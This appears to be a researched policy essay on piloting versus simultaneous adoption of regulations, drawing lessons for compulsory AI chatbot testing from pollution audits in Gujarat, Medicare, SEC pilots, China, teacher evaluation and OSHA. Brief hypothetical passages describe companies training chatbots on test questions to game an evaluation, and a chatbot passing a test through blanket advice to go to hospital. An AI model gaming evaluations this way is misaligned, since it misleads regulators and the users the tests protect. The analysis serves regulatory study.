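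A chatbot regulator could follow the first piece of advice by giving all companies that use the same underlying model the same start date. But if the 50 companies share only four models, the regulator would have only four groups to randomise. It also couldn't realistically freeze 50 commercial products for five years.

A lottery among companies is even less useful for the most capable AI models, which only a few companies develop. A regulator could instead randomise which assessor examines which company, or which results get a second check, and researchers in India have done both.

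### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat, India, introduced compulsory environmental audits for plants with high pollution potential. An audit firm visited each plant three times a year, measured pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the state's pollution board. A plant that failed to submit an audit could lose its water and electricity. But each plant chose its own auditor and paid it directly.

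As safeguards, the scheme limited each team to 15 plants a year and each firm to three consecutive years at the same plant, and it allowed the board to decertify auditors who filed false reports. Even so, the board, the auditors and the plants all told researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one cost around 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the area. Many auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

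Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test an alternative over two years. Their sample was 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. By lottery, 240 plants kept the old system and 233 moved to a new one, which differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
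- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work at an average plant.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20 per cent of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the colleges' readings earned more.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also re-measured a sample of plants under the old system. They found 56 per cent of readings within the legal limits, while the auditors had reported nearly 85 per cent. The auditors had therefore falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as compliant. The gap was larger for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. Auditors reported 7 per cent of these readings above the limit, while the colleges found 59 per cent.

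The auditors' particulate readings also clustered just below the limit. The table gives the share between 75 and 100 per cent of it.

| | Auditors' readings | Colleges' readings |
|---|---|---|
| Plants under the old system | 73% | 19% |
| Plants under the new system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, the new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and these firms reported more pollution at plants under the new system than at those under the old one. The improvement therefore did not come simply from honest firms replacing dishonest ones.

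The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for some of this difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings. The share of readings within the limits barely changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters.

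The board's penalties probably explain this pattern. It threatened to close plants or cut off their power in over 70 per cent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest audits therefore gave a plant slightly over the limit little new reason to clean up.

The flaw in Gujarat's audits was in who chose and paid the auditor, since the colleges used the same methods and equipment and got very different results. But the trial changed four things at once, so it doesn't show that changing who pays would have been enough. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on one another. For example, an auditor who earns more but faces no checks can keep the extra money without reporting more accurately. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped,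 but the researchers did not randomise that change separately.

A small pilot without penalties before 1996 could easily have missed this flaw, because the penalties gave auditors a reason to lie. A bad report could get their client's electricity cut off. The trial began after audits had been compulsory for 13 years, so it exposed the flaw under the conditions that produced it. The Gujarat trial is therefore better evidence for continuing to experiment after a rule takes full effect than for running a pilot beforehand.

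Re-measuring some plants under the old system was enough to show how inaccurate the audits were, and a regulator can do that under any rollout. The lottery was needed to show that the new system caused the improvement. This evidence is valuable to a regulator that has to justify a costly change to companies content with the old test.

The same conflict of interest arises when AI developers pay their own assessors, and an agency could copy part of the remedy by rerunning a random fifth of all chatbot tests. This would catch assessors who had invented scores, but not a chatbot that gets a perfect score both times by telling everyone to go to hospital. Re-measurement worked in Gujarat because the auditors were misreporting a quantity that somebody else could measure correctly. Nobody has an equally reliable way to measure many of the risks that AI tests are supposed to detect.

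A permanent scheme would also need funding, since the auditors were paid from donations and grants raised for the study. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. They warn that the results might weaken over time if the people doing the checks began to collude with the auditors.

### Who stays when a rule becomes optional

Gujarat's plants did not volunteer for the new system, but an AI pilot might well have to rely on companies that volunteer. A payment programme run by Medicare, the US public health insurer for elderly and disabled people, shows how much voluntary participation can matter. The programme, which involved no testing or auditing, was compulsory for two years and then became optional for some of the hospitals, so researchers could see how hospitals responded to it before seeing which ones chose to stay in.

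Medicare traditionally paid separately for many of the services involved in a hip or knee replacement. From April 2016, it set a single price for the operation and the following 90 days of care in 67 randomly chosen metropolitan areas, while 104 others kept the old system. A hospital gained if the total bill was below the set price and could eventually owe money if it was above. Randomising whole areas made it harder for doctors to send expensive patients to a nearby hospital still under the old system.

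*Voluntary Regulation* (Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2021) found that the average bill fell by about $800, or 3 per cent, during the compulsory period, mainly because hospitals sent fewer patients to nursing and rehabilitation facilities. It found no clear sign of worse care. But Medicare saved no money, because the prices it set were close to what it would have paid anyway. Many earlier studies of hospitals that volunteered for similar schemes had reported large savings for the government.

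The compulsory period ended early in many places. In September 2016, 179 members of Congress, led by Representative Tom Price, signed a letter calling compulsory participation unethical and unauthorised. Price later became health secretary and led the effort to reverse the requirement. From 2018, the programme was optional in the 33 of the 67 areas with the lowest past spending, and 73 of the 279 hospitals there stayed in it.

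Before the programme began, the average bills of the hospitals that later stayed were about $1,600 lower than those of the hospitals that left. Many that stayed could expect to profit from the set price without changing anything. They also had higher quality scores, and only 4 per cent were teaching hospitals, compared with 16 per cent of those that left. An evaluator who compared the two groups' bills in 2018 could have credited the programme with a gap that existed before it began and was twice its real average effect.

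A voluntary programme could also attract the hospitals most able to improve, and Einav and colleagues found some evidence of this. During the compulsory period, the hospitals that later stayed had cut their spending on nursing and rehabilitation facilities by $518 per operation, compared with $176 at those that left. But the difference in total savings was small enough to be due to chance, and the researchers concluded that existing low costs mattered much more to which hospitals stayed.

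A voluntary pilot of an AI test would probably attract companies that already have careful documentation and expect to pass. That makes it poorly suited to showing whether the test wrongly passes dangerous chatbots, because if every chatbot submitted is safe, a useless test may give the same results as an excellent one. An agency that cannot compel companies to join could include some chatbots with known faults and see whether the test catches them.

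Compulsory participation is better for learning about a rule, but not necessarily better in other ways. Einav and colleagues estimated that, per operation, the optional programme was worth $127 more to society than the old payment system, and a fully compulsory one would be worth $402 more. These figures assume that hospitals' reluctance to join, beyond what the prices explain, was mostly inertia. If it reflected real costs, such as hiring staff to track patients, letting hospitals leave could be better.

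A later government changed the Medicare programme's staged plan, even though the programme had a randomised design and a fixed five-year term. Medicare used past spending to decide where participation became optional, so the researchers could apply the same criterion to the comparison areas and continue their analysis. If officials had chosen areas one by one for political reasons, the trial might have lost much more of its value.

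### Suspending an old rule for some stocks

A regulator can also run a trial by lifting an existing rule for part of a market. This is useful when the rule has applied to everyone for so long that no comparison group remains. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) did this with a restriction on short selling, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price.

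From 1938, traders on US stock exchanges could sell a share short only above its last price, or at that price if the most recent price change had been upwards. This rule was meant to stop short sellers from driving prices down. Nasdaq, an electronic stock market, had followed a similar rule since 1994. In July 2004, the SEC adopted Regulation SHO, which allowed it to suspend these restrictions for selected stocks.

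In May 2005, the SEC began a pilot that lifted short-sale price restrictions on a third of the stocks in the Russell 3000, an index of large US companies, and kept them on the other two-thirds. According to the SEC's *Economic Analysis of the Short Sale Price Restrictions* (2007), officials sorted the stocks by exchange and trading volume and took every third one, starting with the second, rather than using a lottery. This produced two groups that were statistically similar before the pilot began.

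The SEC's staff found that the restrictions reduced short selling as a share of trading, but found little sign that they protected the market. Without them, prices on the traditional exchanges moved somewhat more within the day, but daily volatility was about the same. If the restrictions had prevented manipulation, removing them should have made sudden falls that soon reversed more common than sudden rises that soon reversed. The staff found no such imbalance.

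When the SEC adopted the regulation, it said it would use the pilot's data in deciding whether to remove or modify the restrictions, according to its *Amendments to Regulation SHO and Rule 10a-1* (2006). It also made the data public so that outside researchers could do their own analysis. At an SEC roundtable, nine of twelve outside experts supported removing the restrictions and the other three gave no direct opinion, according to a speech published by the SEC (2006). The SEC's *Regulation SHO and Rule 10a-1* (2007) then abolished the restrictions from July 2007 and barred exchanges from imposing their own.

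After share prices collapsed in 2008, Harmon and Bar-Yam (2008) argued in *Technical report on the SEC uptick repeal pilot* that the SEC had analysed its own pilot incorrectly. Even a perfect analysis would have been incomplete, because the rule was meant for falling markets and the results came from before the crash. A pilot can only show how a rule performs in conditions that occur while the pilot is running. Similarly, if no model capable of helping to build a biological weapon exists during a pilot of AI evaluations, the pilot cannot show whether a test would recognise one.

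The SEC took three years to get from adopting the pilot to the repeal, even though it had thousands of stocks, daily data and broad support among the experts it consulted. An AI regulator on the same schedule might not finish studying a test until the test was outdated.

### The comparison nobody randomised

The trials in Gujarat, Medicare and the US stock market each compared one rule with another. None compared staged with simultaneous adoption, so they don't show which approach exposes or corrects a flawed test sooner. To test that directly, researchers would have to persuade many governments to choose by lottery how they introduce the same requirement, which few legislatures would agree to. The researchers would then have to follow each government for years to see when it found flaws and whether it fixed them.

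The trials support the narrower conclusion that a comparison group can separate a rule's effects from other changes, and that a regulator can create one before, during or after full adoption. This weakens the case that staging is the only way to learn, since Gujarat's audits and the short-selling restrictions had both applied to everyone for years before they were tested. But both trials came late. The short-selling rule was 67 years old when the SEC first suspended it for a third of the index. A stepped-wedge rollout would have provided a comparison group from the first day, without reopening a settled rule.

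### A legal limit on experiments

A regulator may not have the power to run such a trial. In December 2018, the SEC adopted a second pilot, on the fees that stock exchanges charge. Many exchanges charge one side of a trade and pay a rebate to the other. Critics worried that this encourages brokers to choose exchanges for the fees and rebates rather than for the best deal for their customers. Others argued that rebates improve the prices available to investors.

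The SEC planned to assign 1,460 stocks at random to two equal groups. It would cut the maximum fee from 0.30 to 0.10 cents per share for one group and ban rebates for the other. All other stocks would serve as the comparison group. The New York Stock Exchange and other exchanges sued, and a federal appeals court in Washington struck down the pilot in June 2020.

Judge Edwards (2020), in *New York Stock Exchange LLC v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, wrote for the court that the SEC had exceeded its powers. The SEC had taken no position on whether the existing rules were a problem and had proposed no new rule to fix one. It wanted to impose significant costs on some exchanges merely to collect data that might show whether regulation was needed. The pilot also exempted trading venues that competed with the exchanges, although about a third of trading took place off-exchange.

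Uncertainty about whether a rule works is the best scientific reason to run a trial, but the SEC's refusal to take a side in the debate over fees counted against it in court. The ruling still leaves room for an agency to identify a problem and test a proposed solution, because Edwards stressed that the pilot was not a trial run of a new regulation. One of the three judges went further in a separate opinion. According to Sherry (2020), she thought the SEC could run experimental pilots without specific permission from Congress, but had to explain better why there was a problem and how the rule would help.

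The ruling interprets the SEC's powers under one US statute, so it does not directly govern an AI regulator with its own powers. But it gives companies an argument against any agency that uses a general rule-making power to assign them to a costly test by lottery. A legislature can weaken that argument in advance. In the chatbot case, the law could name missed emergencies as the problem, authorise the agency to randomise the order in which companies face the test, and allow it to try different versions on different groups.

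## Studies of pilots and staggered adoption across regions

Governments often try a new rule in a few places and judge whether it worked before extending it. They rarely choose by lottery who must follow it first. Such a pilot can mislead if the places are unusually favourable or if officials there work harder than usual. Economists have measured both problems, mostly in policies that have little to do with testing. The closest parallel to an AI testing duty is a wave of American laws that required schools to evaluate their teachers.

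### China's policy experiments

Since the 1980s, China's central government has tried out most major reforms in a limited number of provinces, cities or counties, called "experimentation points", before deciding whether to adopt them nationally. In *Policy Experimentation in China*, Wang and Yang (2021) used 19,812 government documents to build a database of 633 of these trials, which central ministries and commissions started between 1980 and 2020 on subjects from carbon trading to farm insurance. The database includes the trials that never became national policy, about 46 per cent of the total, but leaves out local ideas that never won the central government's backing.

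To check whether the sites were typical, Wang and Yang compared economic output per person in participating and non-participating places in the year before each experiment. Where a province had picked its own counties, they compared those counties only with others in the same province. The participating places were richer on average in 80.7 per cent of the experiments. Some of these gaps could be due to chance, but the difference was statistically significant at the 10 per cent level in about half of all experiments.

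This bias toward rich places went against the national planning commission's guidance, which stated that "the experimentation sites should be fairly representative". The bias was slightly larger in simple experiments run by a single ministry, so the ministries did not need rich places mainly for complicated trials. It was also larger where the government had set no timetable for national adoption in advance, and so presumably had most to learn and most needed typical sites.

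Wang and Yang estimate that politicians' incentives account for nearly half of the bias towards richer places. Taking part in a successful experiment was associated with a 22.3 per cent rise in a local politician's chance of promotion, but taking part in a failed one was not. Cities joined more experiments when their leaders had better prospects of promotion. When someone who had worked in a province became a minister, the number of experiments that the ministry assigned to that province rose by 28.8 per cent.

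They measured extra effort through county budgets, matching each experiment to one of six spending categories, such as agriculture. They then checked whether a county that joined a farming experiment raised its farm spending relative to its other spending and to other counties' farm spending that year. Each additional experiment raised spending in the relevant category by about 5 per cent, and by more where local politicians had more to gain. When a policy went national, counties that had not been in the trial showed no such increase, so the trial results partly reflected extra spending that most counties would not make.

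Wang and Yang tested whether the central government allowed for all this when it judged the results, using changes in the trial counties that had nothing to do with the policy. Some counties received a windfall from land sales during a trial because their terrain suited building and interest rates favoured it. A doubling of land revenue for this reason made the policy 2.9 percentage points more likely to become national. A change of local leader during the trial had a similar effect if the new leader had stronger career incentives. The government apparently credited policies with results that came from good luck or ambitious officials.

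Wang and Yang estimate that a policy's effect on local economic growth was 74 per cent smaller after national rollout than at the pilot sites. This estimate comes from their working paper, but the version published in the *Journal of Political Economy* (Wang and Yang 2025) reaches the same conclusions about site selection, effort and the government's failure to correct fully for them. The study does not compare outcomes with and without experimentation, so it does not show that China would have done better to adopt each policy everywhere at once.

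Heilmann (2008), in *Policy Experimentation in China's Economic Rise*, is more favourable, crediting experiments with bringing about radical economic change despite a rigid bureaucracy and strong political opposition. The two accounts are compatible because Heilmann was mainly interested in whether local trials produced new policies, and Wang and Yang in whether the trials measured a policy's effect correctly. A trial in an unusually rich city can show that a reform is possible and win supporters for it, even if it is a bad guide to what the reform will do elsewhere.

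Heilmann also found that experiments succeeded where political elites could benefit from new private and foreign business, but largely failed to provide social goods, which he thought required active supervision by society and strict enforcement by the central government. AI testing probably falls into the second group, because companies bear most of the cost and the public gets most of the benefit.

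*Bottom Up Institutional Change and Growth in China* (2025) disputes how much credit the central government deserves for China's reforms, arguing that many began with farmers, entrepreneurs and junior officials. If so, an AI regulator might learn more by comparing tests that developers and assessors have already devised than by piloting a single official test.

### The same programme at 111 sites

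China's experiments each tried a different policy, which makes it hard to separate the effects of site and policy. An American energy programme avoids this problem because it was nearly the same at every site. The company Opower mailed households letters comparing their electricity use with their neighbours' and suggesting ways to save. By February 2013, 58 electric utilities had run 111 randomised trials of the letters, covering 8.6 million households.

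In *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, Allcott (2015) used the first ten trials to predict the electricity savings in the other 101. He had detailed records on 508,000 households and adjusted for differences in income, housing and other characteristics. His predictions were still too high by 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points. The average saving across all 111 trials was 1.31 per cent of electricity use, so the error was roughly a third to a half of that.

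The lottery within each trial gave a sound estimate for the households at that site, but the sites themselves were not chosen by lottery. Opower's founders talked to between 50 and 100 utilities to sign up the first ten. Utilities in richer and more environmentalist areas were more eager to join, and their customers also responded more to the letters. Many for-profit utilities waited until others had shown results or the law required more conservation, and their customers tended to respond less. Within a single utility, managers often started with the households that used the most electricity, and so had the most to save, and added lighter users later.

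A utility with a limited budget should send the first letters where they will save most, but choosing sites this way can make their results a poor forecast for other sites. Allcott notes that early results can also understate the effect elsewhere, because an organisation keen enough to go first may already have so many similar programmes that one more adds little.

He gives an example from medicine. In the 1990s, two large trials of an operation to treat hardening of the carotid artery in the neck accepted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. The trials found the operation relatively effective, and its use nearly doubled. Researchers later found significantly higher death rates at hospitals outside the trials, where some patients might have done better with drugs. A pilot of AI evaluation requirements could have the same problem if a few leading assessors carry it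 out and a national law then requires hundreds of new ones.

### Compulsory teacher evaluation

Something similar happened with teacher evaluation in American schools. In the 2000s, many school districts rated teachers only as "satisfactory" or "unsatisfactory", and a 2009 study found that those districts rated more than 99 per cent satisfactory. Some cities tried more demanding systems. Washington DC used expert observers, paid large bonuses and dismissed some of the lowest-rated teachers, and several studies found that teaching improved. In Cincinnati, where experienced teachers observed their colleagues, pupils' maths results improved but their English results did not.

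The Obama administration pushed states to adopt such systems, using a $4.35 billion grant competition and exemptions from an earlier federal education law. Between 2012 and 2017, 44 states required school districts to evaluate teachers more rigorously, usually every year. Most of the new systems combined classroom observation with measures of pupils' progress, and could affect whether teachers kept their jobs.

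Bleiberg, Brunner and colleagues (2023), in *Taking Teacher Evaluation to Scale*, used the different starting dates to estimate the effect on test scores. They took scores from nearly every school district between 2009 and 2018 and compared the change after a state's new system became compulsory with the change over the same years in states without one. The comparison would be unfair if scores in the adopting states had already been on a different path, but the researchers found no sign of that in the years before adoption.

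The average effect was close to zero. In the version published in 2025, Bleiberg and colleagues rule out average gains as small as 0.017 standard deviations in test scores and 1.2 percentage points in high school graduation and college enrolment. Weak laws do not seem to explain this, since the working paper found no clear gains even in states that required seven or more of ten recommended features.

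An average near zero can hide differences between states. According to The Hechinger Report, a December 2021 draft of the study found that pupils did better in about half a dozen states and worse in another half-dozen. The working paper also found gains in six states and districts a research organisation had named as exemplary. But the organisation had chosen them partly for their good results, so their gains are weak evidence of what another state should expect.

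The new systems also failed to change most teachers' ratings. Nationally, principals still judged fewer than 1 per cent of teachers unsatisfactory. Most districts had principals do the evaluations instead of hiring expert evaluators, and many principals were ill-prepared to advise teachers across a range of subjects and ages. They concentrated on the paperwork, which was easier for districts to check. Bleiberg and colleagues estimate that the systems cost public schools roughly $2 billion a year. They list other likely reasons for the disappointing results, including opposition from teachers' unions and the lack of higher pay to make up for less secure jobs.

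Chicago's pilot shows that training and help for principals can shrink within a year. A lottery put 44 elementary schools into a new observation system in 2008, and another 48 joined in 2009. Principals in the first group received about 50 hours of training and support during their first year, while those in the second group received two days of training and much less help afterwards.

In *Does Better Observation Make Better Teachers?*, Steinberg and Sartain (2015) found that reading scores in the first group rose by 0.099 standard deviations compared with the schools still waiting. That is enough to close a quarter to a half of the gap between weak and average schools in a large city. They expected the difference to shrink once the second group joined, but it grew slightly, to 0.115 and then 0.12. They concluded that the second group had gained nothing, and they suspect this was because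 it received less support.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the evidence for the first-year gain. By 2009, no school in the trial was still waiting, and both groups were getting the same low level of support. The gap would also have lasted if both groups had improved equally that year. The first-year gain was itself uneven, twice as large in schools with fewer poor pupils and close to zero in the poorest ones. The lottery made the average gain trustworthy, but a principal in a poor neighbourhood could not rely on it to predict the gain at their own school.

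The states' staggered adoption dates allowed researchers to measure the policy's effect, but too late to help the states decide. Thirteen states adopted their systems in 2014, and the last state did so in 2017, four years before the first draft of the national study appeared.

### When early and late adopters differ

Staggered dates can also produce a wrong estimate. Suppose state A requires the medical chatbot test from 2028 and state B from 2030. In each state, the test cuts missed emergencies by one per 100,000 users in its first year and by one more each year after that, as companies fix more faults.

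| Missed emergencies per 100,000 users | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A (test from 2028) | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| State B (test from 2030) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

State A is a bad comparison for measuring what the test did in state B, because state A's own test was still producing improvements in 2030. Missed emergencies fell by one in both states that year, so the test would appear to have done nothing in B, even though it worked in both.

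The usual statistical method for staggered adoption averages many comparisons, some of which can be of this kind. Bleiberg and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis, comparing each year's adopters only with the six states that never adopted a new system. The effect was still close to zero. This solves the problem in the table but relies heavily on California, Iowa, Montana, Nebraska, Vermont and Wyoming being a good guide to what would have happened in the other 44 states without new systems.

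The reasons for a state's timing can also matter. If a state requires chatbot tests just after a scandal, its companies may already be fixing their products, and researchers will then credit the tests with improvements that were coming anyway. Other laws may change at the same time, as when seventeen states altered teachers' job protection while teacher evaluation reforms were spreading. Bleiberg and colleagues controlled for 19 other education policies and got much the same result.

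Even a correct estimate for early adopters may be wrong for later ones. Between 2003 and 2013, China tried letting more than 1,100 counties deal directly with their province instead of going through the city government above them. The first counties were much richer than average, but by 2007 the newcomers were poorer. Wang and Yang found that the reform helped the economies of richer counties and harmed those of poorer ones. Poor counties that joined early also did badly, so late joining alone does not explain the harm.

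Results from the first counties alone would have supported extending the reform to the whole country, where Wang and Yang estimate that its net effect would have been zero. The central government ended the experiment in 2015 without adopting the reform nationally, though Wang and Yang do not show that the harm to poorer counties was the reason. Still, the later stages reached the places the reform harmed before it could be adopted nationally, which is what a staged rollout is supposed to do, although the process took more than a decade.

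### What volunteers would hide in an AI pilot

Suppose the health agency invites companies to try the chatbot test before it becomes compulsory. Ten of the 50 companies already employ doctors and keep good test records, so taking part costs them $50,000 each. The other 40 would have to start from nothing, which would cost them $200,000 each. If only five of the well-prepared companies volunteer, the agency will record an average cost of $50,000, although the average across the industry is $170,000. Recruiting the other five well-prepared companies would double the size of the pilot, but the recorded average would still be $50,000.

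The pilot would also understate gaming. The ten well-prepared companies expect to pass honestly, so they have little reason to train their chatbots on the test questions. If half of the other 40 would fail an honest test, 20 companies have a strong reason to cheat, and none of them is in the pilot. Adding penalties would not fix this, because a company that expects to pass has little reason to cheat to avoid them.

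These numbers are invented. The evidence that volunteers differ comes from fields such as energy and health care, and includes the hospitals that stayed in Medicare's payment programme when it became optional. The bias in cost may also be in the opposite direction, because a volunteer that wants good publicity may assign its best engineers to the pilot.

Bad results from a pilot like this are more reliable than good ones. If experienced assessors wrongly pass a dangerous chatbot from a careful company, less experienced ones will probably make the same mistake elsewhere.

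### Making a pilot more representative

The most direct remedy is to choose participants by lottery and require them to take part. Chicago did this, and its two groups of schools were very similar at the start. But the district had first limited the pilot to four of its 17 elementary school areas and left out schools with new principals. If an AI regulator similarly excused new companies, its pilot would leave out some of the participants most likely to struggle.

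A lottery also achieves little if those chosen can refuse. For trials of a US job-training programme, researchers approached 200 training centres and 16 agreed to take part. Critics pointed out that the 16 might not represent the rest, but the samples were too small to show whether they did.

In China's policy experiments, sites that the central government assigned were closer to typical than those in experiments that accepted volunteers. However, ministers' favouritism towards provinces where they had worked appeared almost entirely among the assigned sites. A regulator that makes participation compulsory should therefore choose companies at random, with separate draws for large and small ones so that both take part. Tighter central control may have other drawbacks too. *Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2026) found that China's turn towards central control after 2013 reduced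 local adaptation of policies, often at an economic cost.

A pilot should also run on a normal budget, with only the training, money and assessors that companies will have once the rule applies to everyone. Chicago's second year came close to this, but only because the district's support had declined. Extra money does not always make a pilot look successful. The Gates Foundation's programme put $575 million into improving teacher evaluation in three large school districts and four groups of charter schools, and after five years pupils' achievement and graduation rates had hardly changed. To measure how much support matters, an agency could give extra help to only half of its pilot companies.

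Statistical adjustment is a weaker remedy. Allcott had good data on hundreds of thousands of households and still could not correct for how unusual the first utilities were. An AI regulator would have data on only a handful of companies and would know much less about which differences matter. It could lower its estimate of a pilot's benefits by 74 per cent, as Wang and Yang's estimate suggests, but that figure is for the effect of Chinese policies on economic growth and may be far from the right discount for a chatbot test.

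Finally, the agency could decide in advance what would count as failure. For example, it could promise not to extend the test if a second assessor reached a different verdict on more than one chatbot in ten. A pilot could still pass because it was lucky or well funded. None of the studies of China, Opower or teacher evaluation tested this remedy, so the case for it rests on reasoning. In about 31 per cent of China's experiments, the central government did something closer to the opposite by setting out a detailed timetable for national adoption before the trial began.

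## Case histories of tests made compulsory all at once

When a government skips the pilot, the faults in a requirement appear only after everyone has to obey it. This happened in the United States with workplace safety rules in 1971 and with a financial test for two mortgage companies in 2002. Both are well known because they went wrong. A 1962 law that made drug companies prove their products work has a much better reputation. These cases can show how long flaws lasted and what kept them in place. Because they were picked for their outcomes, and nobody has counted the requirements that took effect at once and caused no trouble, they cannot show how often a simultaneous rollout fails.

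### Thousands of safety rules in one year

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 led to a new agency, OSHA, and Congress wanted it to protect workers quickly. For two years after the act took effect on 28 April 1971, OSHA could adopt existing federal standards and "national consensus standards" without publishing a draft or taking comments. *Kiewit Power Constructors* (2018), a ruling by OSHRC, the commission that hears disputes over OSHA's penalties, describes this power. Consensus standards were voluntary guidelines from private bodies such as the American National Standards Institute. OSHA published the first of them on 29 May 1971. By one count, it adopted more than 4,000 standards for general industry in its first year.

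Many of these standards made poor law. According to an early critique on the Cato Institute's website, OSHA's editors changed "should" to "shall" and often cut the words that limited a standard to particular circumstances. As a result, OSHA prohibited employees from putting ice in drinking water. The ladder standard filled 22 pages of small print, much of it irrelevant to safety, because it was originally a specification for manufacturers. A legislature could make the same mistake by taking a benchmark that researchers designed for comparing AI models and requiring a minimum score on it before a model can be sold.

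People noticed these flaws once inspectors could fine companies for violations. Before the act passed, industry had argued that federal standards were unnecessary because companies already followed the consensus ones. Bill Brogan, who joined OSHA soon after it began, recalled in EHS Today's *Seven Decades of Safety* the "howls" that followed over a 1920s standard on split-front toilet seats. A silly rule can stay in a voluntary standard for fifty years because nobody has to obey it.

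OSHA took longer to remove the silly rules. Between 1973 and 1975, it dropped several, including one that required "retiring rooms" for women, according to the Department of Labor's *John Stender Administration, 1973-1975*. In 1977, the agency's new head, Eula Bingham, told inspectors to ignore violations unrelated to safety or health. The following year, OSHA eliminated 928 provisions, about 10 per cent of the wording of its standards, according to *The Labor Department in The Carter Administration*, by the labour secretary, Marshall (1981).

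By then, the trivial rules had damaged OSHA's reputation. The Department of Labor's *Eula Bingham Administration, 1977-1981* recounts that three of President Carter's advisers called the agency "the leading national symbol of over regulation" in May 1977. They wanted the government to consider replacing OSHA's safety rules, but not its health rules, with economic incentives. Carter dropped the idea after trade unions objected, but Congress later exempted many small employers from the safety rules for a year. Opponents can therefore use trivial rules, such as one about toilet seats, to attack a whole package, including its rules about dangerous machinery.

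### Chemical limits that OSHA could not update

OSHA's first standards also included limits on more than 400 chemicals in workplace air. An inspector measures how much of a chemical is in the air, and the employer passes if the amount is below the limit. If the limit is too high, workers can fall ill in a factory that passes every inspection.

OSHA's *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014) traces about 400 of these limits to a 1968 list from the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists, a professional body. About 25 more came from the American Standards Association. Most of the limits are based on a chemical's immediate effects and don't account for newer research on illness from long exposure to smaller amounts. This kind of flaw attracts much less attention than a ban on ice, because workers may not fall ill for decades and employers have no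 reason to complain about a lenient limit.

The hygienists kept revising their list, but OSHA left most of its copy unchanged. In 1989, OSHA tried to catch up in one step. It used the 1987–88 edition of the list to decide which chemicals to consider, then lowered the limits for 212 and set limits for 164 more. It discussed over 2,000 studies, surveyed 5,700 companies and estimated that the new limits would prevent an average of 683 deaths a year.

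The update had wide support from industry and unions, but some groups on each side sued. Industry groups objected that OSHA had covered too many chemicals in too little time, while unions thought several of the limits were too weak. They challenged 23 of the 428 limits, but in 1992 a federal appeals court struck down all 428. It ruled that OSHA had not adequately shown, for each chemical, that the old limit left workers at significant risk, or that each affected industry could meet the new one. OSHA (1993) then revoked the new limits and continued to enforce the earlier ones.

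Congress let OSHA copy its original exposure limits in bulk, without having to show that they were adequate, but required the normal procedure for any change after the first two years. The courts then made that procedure more demanding. In 1980, the Supreme Court rejected a stricter limit for benzene because OSHA had not first found that the existing limit left workers at significant risk. From then on, OSHA had to prove that an old limit was inadequate before it could replace it.

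OSHA had no more success when it tried smaller steps. In the mid-1990s, it narrowed a list of 60 priority chemicals to 20 and then to seven, studied those seven for several years, and decided not to proceed with new limits for any of them. It found that workers' exposure to some had already fallen substantially and that companies had voluntarily introduced controls, so the old limits did less harm than might be expected from their age. For others, the necessary analysis would have taken too much of the agency's time and money. At a meeting on these plans, almost everyone from industry and labour agreed that the limits needed updating, but no group fully supported OSHA's approach.

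In 2014, OSHA wrote that workers were still covered by essentially the same limits as forty years earlier. It has not completed a general update since, so most of the 1971 limits still appear to be in force in 2026, nearly six decades after the hygienists published their list.

The ice rule and the chemical limits came from the same shortcut in the same year, so simultaneous rollout alone cannot explain why some flaws lasted so much longer than others. Scrapping a pointless rule saves employers money and does workers little harm, but lowering a chemical limit can be expensive for employers, and OSHA has to defend the new limit in court with detailed evidence. The probability that an agency fixes a flawed rule, *r* in the earlier five-year example, was fairly high for the trivial rules and close to zero for most of the chemicals.

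A pilot would probably have caught the trivial rules, since inspectors would have come across many of them in the first few factories. It would have done little for the chemical limits, because diseases that take decades to develop would not have shown up in two or three years. It would also have delayed protection. By 2014, OSHA had adopted comprehensive standards for only about 30 substances. Without the shortcut, hundreds of other chemicals might have no federal limit.

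The 1970 act let OSHA adopt standards quickly, and it should also have given the agency a quick way to revise them. Congress could, for example, have let OSHA adopt each new edition of the hygienists' list as easily as it had adopted the 1968 edition. But a private body would then, in effect, have been writing the law.

### A stress test that two companies passed until they failed

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy American mortgages from lenders or guarantee them. By mid-2008, they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of home loans. A 1992 law created a regulator for them, OFHEO, and required it to design a stress test to calculate whether each company would survive a severe downturn. The result determined how much capital each company had to hold to absorb losses.

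The law fixed part of the test, including its ten-year length and the size of the interest-rate shocks. OFHEO spent almost a decade on the rest. It published proposals in 1996 and 1999 and a final rule in 2001, and the test took effect for both companies in the third quarter of 2002.

Each quarter, the calculation began with the mortgages that a company already held or guaranteed. It assumed that interest rates would move sharply and that house prices would follow the path they had taken in Texas and three neighbouring states between 1984 and 1993. A statistical model then predicted how many borrowers would default in each of the next 40 quarters. The company passed if it had enough capital to cover the projected losses, plus 30 per cent for management and operational risks.

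The test was not obviously careless. When it took effect, admirers called it "state of the art". In a series published by Fannie Mae, the economist Joseph Stiglitz and two co-authors concluded that a company that met the standard had "effectively zero" risk of insolvency.

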